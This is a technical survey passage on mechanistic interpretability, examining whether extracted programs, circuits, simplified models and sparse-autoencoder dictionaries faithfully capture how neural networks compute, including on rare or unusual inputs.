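To extract a program, the researchers test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They run PySR, the genetic symbolic regression program, on the inputs and outputs of each arithmetic subnetwork. They then work backwards from the final output, ignoring any variable whose output weight is below a chosen threshold and replacing each remaining variable with its formula.

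The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00, to two decimal places, on 20 of 24 integer tasks. Accuracy was 0.99 on binary addition, which MIPS had solved perfectly. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent, such as the height of a falling object. The benchmark left out tasks whose rules do not fit PySR's usual operators, such as detecting palindromes.

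Some attention heads fitted neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues regard them as noise, arguing that their outputs are tiny, duplicate other variables or go unused. They traced the outputs of two such heads, one in a network that computes AND and one in a network that finds the smaller of two numbers, and found that nothing later in the network used them. This is good evidence, because an unused variable cannot affect the answer on any input, however rare. It is conclusive only if each head's weight in the output layer is exactly zero, not just below the threshold.

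The evidence is weaker for heads that are connected but have small effects. Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold on three tasks. Pruning shortened the program for adding two numbers from 34 lines to 28 without changing its error, and the program for subtracting them from 33 to 22 with a negligible change in error. The third program stayed at 34 lines. These errors are averages on simple tasks, so they might not reveal a rare mistake. The extracted program for finding the smaller of two numbers had a root-mean-square error of 0.004. A mistake of one whole unit on one input in 100,000 would alone produce an error of only 0.003. A better test would be to delete each unexplained head from the trained network and report the largest change in any answer.

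The published programs also show how simplification can hide duplicate computation. In the network that adds the last two numbers, two heads both fetch the previous number, and the output layer weights them at about 1.00 and 0.01. The simplified formula, current number plus previous number, gives the correct output but omits the second head.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by simplifying the network itself. They trained oversized networks on three tasks, penalising large output weights. The extracted programs shrank from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42 and from 96 to 34, and the errors stayed low. These shorter programs can be faithful because the penalty changed the network, whereas a penalty applied during extraction changes only the program.

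They also showed that networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. For a simulated spring, a network normally learned to calculate each output y from the two previous outputs and the current input x:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs, the network learned an equivalent rule:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second. Both have three terms, so a researcher could not tell from the outputs or the length of the formula which rule a given network uses.

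### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, the network with 85 error-free circuits for "a differs from b", had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found the circuits by running every possible one as a separate network. For each of the 85, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

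They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could implement it. To test each placement, they set a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change to the matching neurons, and checked that the algorithm's and the network's answers still matched. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each of the two algorithms they tried.

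Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

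These counts are as high as they are partly because the tests are lenient. The full network may not rely on a circuit that can do the task on its own, so a test of completeness might eliminate many of the 85. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that changes values inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by its simplicity, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Two explanations can also easily tie in simplicity. A neuron can invert an input by giving it a negative weight, so it is reasonable to count only ANDs and ORs when measuring how much a network computes. By that count, the two formulas given earlier for "a differs from b" both take three operations, although one was shorter when NOT was also counted.

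For some purposes, the choice between these explanations may not matter. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. All the explanations of the tiny network give the right answer for all four combinations of a and b, so choosing the wrong one would not hide an exception. The choice would matter to someone editing the network, because the explanations differ on which neurons to change.

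### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the best-studied case of two networks doing the same task differently. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues later trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that some used another method.

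Both methods start by representing each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The "clock" method multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3, and both pairs add up to 6. The direction of the midpoint therefore gives the sum. The network has to treat opposite directions as the same, since 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock but have a midpoint in the direction of 9. This requires only an absolute value, which is easier for many networks to compute than a product.

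The two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On a clock face this happens with 1 and 7 and with 2 and 8, so the method cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

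Zhong and colleagues compared these formulas with the scores of a network whose attention they had fixed so that it could not multiply. When they restricted the network to one circle, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores and the pizza formula about 99 per cent. The restricted network also failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza method predicts. As the clock method predicts, a standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. These tests identify the method much better than the network's answers do, because they involve changing the network and checking a prediction about where it will fail.

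A search for the shortest program could easily have chosen the wrong method. The clock formula is the pizza formula without its first factor. With 59 numbers that factor is never zero, so for any one circle the two formulas rank the answers in the same order for every pair of inputs. A search based only on the answers would therefore not need the factor. But the factor is below 0.1 for 4 of the 59 possible differences between a and b, or about 7 per cent of pairs. For those pairs, the shorter formula predicts strong evidence from a circle that actually provides almost none.

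The networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. Keeping only one circle in the network with fixed attention reduced its accuracy to 32.8 per cent, while keeping three gave 91.4 per cent.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explain why trained networks seldom use the shortest method. One circle, or frequency, is enough to solve the task, but the correct answer then scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Each additional frequency widens the gap. Their theorem shows that for numbers modulo 59, five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For numbers modulo 59,000,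 eleven are enough. A program with one frequency would be shorter and give the same answers, but it would describe most trained networks poorly.

McCracken and colleagues also argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups. The groups are approximate because the frequencies usually do not divide the modulus exactly. They found this structure in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

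*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a different way to unify the methods. Two positions on a circle together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and modular addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a circle. Under this hypothesis, clocks, pizzas and related networks all compute this map but break it into different intermediate steps.

Both proposals cover more networks with a single account by leaving out details. Neither account specifies whether a particular network's confidence depends on a − b, the property that distinguishes a pizza from a clock. The general account may be preferable for learning what trained networks have in common, but predicting where one network is likely to fail requires the specific one.

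### Rival accounts of group composition

Modular addition combines elements of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements combine to give a third. Combining two rearrangements of a list into one is another example. McCracken and colleagues recount how Chughtai and colleagues extended the clock method to groups in general. In their account, the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, just as the clock method combines rotations.

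Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized classes that a group can be divided into. For example, rearrangements can be classified by where they send the first item. If one rearrangement sends it to third place, and the next sends whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination sends it to fifth. A network can narrow down the answer by tracking several such classifications.

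Wu and colleagues later tried to use explanations of how the networks work to derive guarantees of their accuracy, and found the earlier accounts incomplete. McCracken and colleagues think the coset circuits fit their own theory, because the approximate groups of candidates in modular addition generalise cosets. Researchers had every weight of these small networks and knew exactly what task the networks performed, yet plausible accounts still conflicted. A neat mathematical account of a task can seem convincing before anyone has checked how much of the network it explains.

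### Laws of gravity from a network that predicts orbits

The physics examples earlier involved fitting equations to measurements. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fitted equations to the outputs of a network instead. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

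F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The researchers trained the network further to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems. They then ran PySR on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each to find a formula in terms of the masses and the distance. Each sample produced a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not include the distance.

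Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, rather than one general law. The experiment gives good evidence that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, since the same procedure recovered that law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities. It gives much less evidence about what the network computed instead. All five samples came from the same trained network, which computes one fixed function of its inputs. The formulas differed because PySR was given different samples of that function and probably could not express it well in terms of two masses and a distance.

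The oracle also shows that extraction can recover a law the model does not use. It predicted the force in a new case by finding the two most similar cases in its data, and it contained no equation for gravity. PySR nevertheless recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The law accurately summarized the oracle's outputs because the stored cases obeyed it. Even if PySR had also recovered Newton's law from the transformer's predictions, that would not have shown that the transformer was using it.

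Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network's internals and traced part of its failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. This was a serious handicap because calculating a force requires accurate distances.

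Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions a network received and tested which quantities they could read from its activations with a linear formula. When a network received only the last two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and the dimensions of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When it received 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the orbit's dimensions and 0.9 for the force. They infer that the first network calculates forces, as Newton did, while the second fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler did.

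The networks given more positions made better predictions, so a researcher who trained for accuracy alone would probably get the ellipse method, even though Newton's law generates every orbit in the data. The evidence for either method is incomplete, because a quantity can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. A more direct test would be to change the encoded force or ellipse and check whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

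### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models correctly answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many partial rules, instead of the obvious short program, subtraction. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

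In the smaller Llama model, they first found a circuit for arithmetic with an average faithfulness of 0.96, measured by the score of the correct answer. They then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to other features, such as the first number being even or a number falling in a certain range. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they usually give the correct answer the highest score.

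An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type, accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem had a much larger effect than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply. This is evidence about the mechanism because the rules predict where accuracy will fall when particular neurons are disabled.

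The rules describe the neurons only approximately. The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's predictions by more than 60 per cent, so a neuron labelled "first number is even" could fail to respond to some even numbers. On average, problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A list of the rules without their exceptions may therefore miss part of the reason for the model's errors.

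Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit using only problems that the model solved correctly, to reduce noise. Ordinary subtraction fits all such problems and is far shorter than thousands of partial rules, so a search based on answers alone would choose it. Using only correct answers leaves out the model's mistakes, where the two explanations differ most clearly. MIPS has a similar limitation because it excluded tasks that its networks had not learned perfectly.

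The partial rules may not be universal either. The models in the study represent each number up to some limit as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. They also cite Zhou and colleagues, who found Fourier features, the kind of wave pattern used in the clock method, in language models doing addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a larger collection of rules.

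### When a short program identifies the mechanism

Matching all of a network's answers is weak evidence that the network follows a program's steps, even if the program is short. Newton's law matched the outputs of a system that looked up similar cases, and subtraction matches a language model's correct answers. The evidence is stronger if researchers can read the program's variables from the network's internal states and the program predicts what happens when they change those states. The pizza formula passed such a test when Zhong and colleagues restricted their network to one circle. Méloux and colleagues showed with tiny networks that several programs may pass even this kind of test, so the most informative changes are those for which the programs predict different results.

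Length is a reasonable way to choose between different names for the same states, as MIPS does when it labels clusters, but a poor way to choose between programs with different steps, because training does not reward a network for having a short description. A network may use extra circles to make its answers more reliable, or use partial rules because they were easy to learn.

Changing a network's internal states tests a program only on the inputs the researcher uses, so rare inputs need separate checks. In the smallest cases, researchers can test everything. A binary adder with four states and four possible pairs of input digits has only 16 transitions. Checking them all, and confirming that the states stay distinct, would cover inputs of any length. Researchers could also run the smaller Llama model on all 501,501 addition problems with non-negative integers and a sum of at most 1,000.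 This would give a complete list of the model's mistakes in that range, which a proposed set of partial rules should be able to predict.

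## Do small circuits behave like the whole model on unusual inputs?

Researchers can check every transition of a small binary adder, but they can test a circuit in a language model only on a sample of prompts. Published circuits usually match the model fairly well on average, but researchers have found prompts on which some of them give quite different answers from the model. Some of these mismatches occur because the circuit lacks part of the model's computation, and others come mainly from how researchers ran the test.

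### How researchers find and test a circuit

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the indirect object, Mary. According to Wang and colleagues (2022), some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To find such a circuit, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as Sally, so that nothing in the prompt makes Mary a better answer than John. An edge belongs in the circuit if replacing its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt makes the model clearly less likely to answer Mary rather than John.

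To test the finished circuit, researchers ablate all the edges outside it at once. They measure the model's preference as Mary's score minus John's. If this is b for the full model on the original prompt, b′ for the full model on the corrupted prompt and m for the circuit, then the circuit's faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

If the three values are 4, 0 and 3.4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85.

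The two prompts differ by only one name, so the edges outside the circuit still carry accurate information about the shop and the bag. If the model used the information about the bag to help choose a name, a circuit that left out this computation could still score well.

### A million pairs of prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied a harsher test, searching for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their full models. Two were GPT-2 Small circuits, one for identifying indirect objects and one for predicting a later year. The third came from a four-layer model and predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

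For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and calculated the KL divergence between the model and the circuit for all million pairs. The prompts in a pair could therefore differ in place and object as well as names. They also tested the stricter pairing from the original studies, which kept the place and object the same. The table gives the divergences in nats.

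| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, six of the ten worst indirect-object pairs involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces again had especially large divergences.

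The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this on their own. Four of the six romantic pairs reuse one sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the worst pair involves a basketball instead. Across the ten pairs, the right answer is usually a woman's name and the names in the corrupted prompt are usually men's, so gender may also matter.

Judging by its wrong answers, the circuit also seems to have failed because signals from the corrupted prompt overrode it. In eight of the ten pairs, its most likely next word was "them", which is a natural way to continue a corrupted prompt such as "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". Something similar happened in the docstring task, where seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which was not in the original prompt.

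The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely year was the same as the model's. Those pairs also follow a predictable pattern. A war that began in 1694 can end in only a few years of that century. In the corrupted prompts, the war always begins in a year ending in 01, so it can end in almost any year of the century. The signals from outside the circuit therefore favour a much wider range of years than the original prompt does.

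### Was the free pairing fair?

One could object that the original researchers never claimed their circuits would work with such different corrupted prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out, however, that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object. The model doesn't need that information for the task, and all the prompts still follow the same template.

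This is a good reply if the claim is that the explanation covers everything relevant to the task. If signals about a garden and a drink can change the answer, the explanation omits the influence of the edges that carry them. The reply is weaker if the claim is only that the circuit accounts for the difference between two nearly identical prompts.

The original pairing reduces the average divergence for indirect objects by almost 90 per cent, but the maximum by only about 40 per cent. For docstrings, it reduces the average by about 65 per cent and the maximum by 17 per cent. The choice of pairing therefore explains most of the poor averages but much less of the worst cases. The comparison for indirect objects may not be exact, because the worst sentences use "went to" in one test and "had a lot of fun at" in the other.

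The results with the original pairing are also easier to trust, because some of the freely paired figures seem inconsistent. In two of the ten worst freely paired cases, the circuit's most likely word is the right name, yet the listed divergence is above 13 nats. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the most likely one must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is almost certain of that token, the divergence should be at most about 11 nats.

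With the original pairing, the indirect-object circuit seems adequate on average but wrong on a few inputs. If the model is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 nats means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55 per cent, and a divergence of 8.83 nats means a probability of about 1 in 6,800. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the circuit predicted the giver's name instead of the recipient's. For example, when Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, the model predicts Stephen and the circuit predicts Jacob.

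Something outside the circuit probably helps suppress the giver's name in these sentences. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These are three of the eight objects in the data set, so chance would give about four. Rachel is the giver in four of the ten, so particular names may matter as well as objects.

The greater-than circuit's remaining errors are mild. For a period that began in 1520, the model's top predictions for the last two digits of the end year are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit still predicts a later year, but it doesn't favour round numbers as the model does.

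### Backups that a small circuit leaves out

A circuit can also fail on unusual inputs because it lacks a backup. Suppose either of two attention heads, A and B, is enough to switch on a later component, an arrangement called an OR gate. On a prompt that activates both, removing A changes nothing, because B is still there. A search such as ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time, will therefore delete A if it starts with A. Removing B then changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A.

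This matters if the two heads respond to different inputs. Suppose both heads activate on 999 of 1,000 prompts and only B activates on the remaining one. A circuit that keeps B is right on every prompt, while one that keeps A instead is wrong on that one. The circuits are the same size and have almost the same average score, so the order of the search may determine which one a researcher reports.

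*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this problem with three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning one whose removal does the most damage, contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

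Most searches use "noising", which starts from the original prompt and inserts corrupted signals. "Denoising" starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the original signals. Restoring either input of an OR gate switches it on, so denoising can find both inputs. Restoring only one input of an AND gate has no effect. Chen and colleagues worked out what each type of search should find and confirmed it on a toy transformer.

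| Search method | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| One edge at a time (ACDC) | All AND and ADDER edges, some OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, some AND edges |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | All AND and ADDER edges, some OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, some AND edges |
| Gradient estimates (edge attribution patching) | All AND and ADDER edges, no OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, no AND edges |

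The toy model shows why gradient estimates miss OR gates. Its OR gate has the output

1 − max(0, 1 − x)

where x is the number of active heads. When both heads are active, x is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero and both edges appear unimportant. Hanna and colleagues use a version that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted input and the original. In this toy case, x would rise from 0 to 2 and the output would change over the first half of the path, so both edges should get some credit.

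Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of test and deleting an edge only if the combined effect is small. They tried this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit harmed the model's performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit contained more of what the model relied on. Repeated searches also gave more consistent results with the combined test. For indirect-object circuits of 5,000 edges found with learned masks, two noising-only circuits differed by about 510 more edges on average than two combined circuits did.

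In the indirect-object circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected if the heads back each other up. The labels for individual gates are less certain, because the method assumes that noising and denoising circuits are comparable when they have the same number of edges.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than ordinary ones. That makes sense, because when a prompt activates both inputs to an OR gate, either one is enough, so a faithfulness score on such prompts can't detect a missing backup. The combined search also averages over prompts, so it can still delete an edge that matters on very few of them.

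### Simplified attention on new kinds of input

Researchers can simplify what the parts of a network compute instead of removing any of them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small transformers this way and compared them with the originals on unfamiliar data.

The first task was to close brackets in the right order. Two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They were then tested on predicting closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting than in the training data.

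An attention head sets how much weight to give each earlier position by comparing two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. In these models, each vector had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues found the directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences and discarded the rest. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost all correct. With eight directions, it did poorly on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

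The simplified vectors still recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but they lost some of the finer differences between depths. Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar sequences when choosing the directions might reduce the gap. But the method can still discard a feature that matters on new inputs if the feature varies too little.

Another simplification made the model look better at handling deeply nested brackets than it was. In the original, the second layer's attention head usually gives most of its attention to the matching opening bracket and a little to others. Friedman and colleagues replaced this with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes answered wrongly there because it gave too much attention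 to other brackets, even when the correct one scored highest.

They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Models with simplified attention heads matched the originals less often on the new languages, a statistically significant difference. The gap was largest when the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier word, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. In the most extreme case, they simplified one head that helps to copy earlier words, and the model's predictions for repeated words then matched the original's 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language.

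Not every new kind of input caused a gap. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict the bracket type. In a third task, turning instructions into commands, there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training.

### Reworded prompts and larger models

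Recent studies have tested circuits on groups of reworded prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made several variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. An indirect-object prompt might mention three people instead of two, or use single letters as names. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's edges, then tested it on the other variants.

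In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For indirect objects alone, both circuits worked in 3 pairs, only one in 14, and neither in 4. In a task that asked which object was in a particular box, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

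These results don't mean that the model has a separate mechanism for every variant. When only one circuit works on both sets of prompts, it may contain the whole of the other circuit. Even in the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on both sets, the two typically shared 45 per cent of the edges that appeared in either, compared with about 55 per cent for the other pairs. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, both circuits worked on both sets of prompts in all nine pairs.

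Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared the most important edges for individual prompts in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and found that the models used different circuits for different sentence templates. When GPT-2 Small had to make a verb agree with its subject, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They also found different circuits for different templates in models that other researchers had trained to use few connections.

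The strongest counter-example also concerns verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that carries over to other templates, natural sentences, and held-out subjects and verbs. The circuit scored 83 per cent on its main template and between 81 and 88 per cent on most of six altered versions. The exception was the version that added an adverb before the verb.

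Wu and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that a circuit with a good average faithfulness score can have a terrible score on a particular prompt. They found that most of the extreme scores came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so a very small model effect can make it enormous. If the model shifts a probability by 0.005 and the circuit shifts it by 0.105, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the two shifts differ by only 0.1. This doesn't explain the adversarial results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, because they used KL divergence, which involves no such division.

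The newer work supports the finding that a circuit can fail on ordinary-looking prompts, and extends it to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also shows that a circuit can carry over to new prompts, depending on the task and on how the prompts differ. A good average score on one set of prompts is not enough to predict whether it will.

### Size, ablation or choice of prompts?

A small circuit can perform well. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested circuits from GPT-2 Small by setting everything outside them to zero. An indirect-object circuit found by ACDC, with 2.45 per cent of the edges, chose the right name 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. Yu and colleagues found another circuit by training a mask to work with the other edges set to zero. It had 2.97 per cent of the edges and chose the right name every time.

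The ACDC circuit failed largely because the search had used a gentler ablation than the test. Yu and colleagues measured the similarity between an edge's signals on original and corrupted prompts, where 1 means the signals point in the same direction. For indirect objects, the average was 0.996 when the corrupted prompt closely matched the original and about 0.6 when it was an unrelated sentence. An edge that a search has supposedly removed can therefore still carry nearly all its original signal. This may also be why free pairing raised the average divergence so much in the adversarial tests.

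Yu and colleagues prefer setting removed edges to zero because this removes all the information they carry. But zeros can also put a model in an unnatural state, so a mask trained with them might find edges that can do the task in a way the intact model seldom uses. The resulting circuit's perfect accuracy was also an average over ordinary prompts, so it might still fail on the rare sentences where the older circuit failed.

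The failures on reworded prompts seem to depend more on which prompts the search used. Rai and colleagues used an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes to find one circuit in Llama. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits of the same size found for only one task scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Five per cent of the edges was therefore enough for both tasks when the search included both.

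Size and data both contributed to the gaps that Friedman and colleagues found with reduced vectors. Four directions were enough for familiar brackets but not for new ones, and the researchers had chosen those directions using only training data. The rule that gave all attention to one bracket did not depend on any data, so its error came from the simplification itself. The preference for small circuits most clearly causes the error when a circuit is missing a backup, because the search drops an edge precisely when the remaining edges are sufficient on the tested prompts.

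Including unusual prompts in the search may not be enough if they are rare. In the equal mixture, each task supplied half of the prompts, but a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in 1,000 would have 1/500 of that weight in the average. Rai and colleagues warn that a search may recover such mechanisms only partially, and suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other's prompts, this grouping largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method also needs enough examples of a rare mechanism to form a group.

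## Do sparse features and parameter components miss rare computation?

Circuit searches give little weight to a mechanism that few prompts use. Feature dictionaries and parameter decompositions penalise an entry or component only where it is active, so keeping a rare one adds little to the total penalty. Dictionaries have still left out rare concepts, mainly because they had too few entries. The preference for few active entries has also produced entries that seem to have a simple meaning but have unnoticed exceptions.

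### Two limits on a dictionary

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry and sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The sparsity penalty, weighted by λ as before, limits how many entries are active at once, and the researcher sets the total number of entries separately. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed number of active entries.

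The two limits affect rare features differently. Suppose that a network adds a feature of strength s to its activations on a share p of tokens, in a direction that no other entry covers. Without an entry for the feature, the squared error on each of those tokens is s². With one, the entry's best strength is s − λ/2, which leaves a small error and adds a penalty. The net saving, averaged over all tokens, is

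p(s − λ/2)²

If s is 4 and λ is 2, the entry reduces the total on each affected token from 16 to 7. The share p affects the size of the overall reduction but not whether there is one. The sparsity penalty therefore removes features based on weakness rather than rarity, and a dictionary with unlimited entries and training data would include every such feature stronger than λ/2.

When entries are limited, features compete for them, and frequent features have a large advantage. If we ignore λ, a feature that appears on one token in a million must be about 32 times as strong as one that appears on one token in a thousand to produce the same saving.

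### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this effect in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

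The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. To look for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, had a language model describe the five most active entries, and asked a person whether any description referred specifically to that concept.

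They then compared the presence of an entry with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. (An entry counted as dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.)

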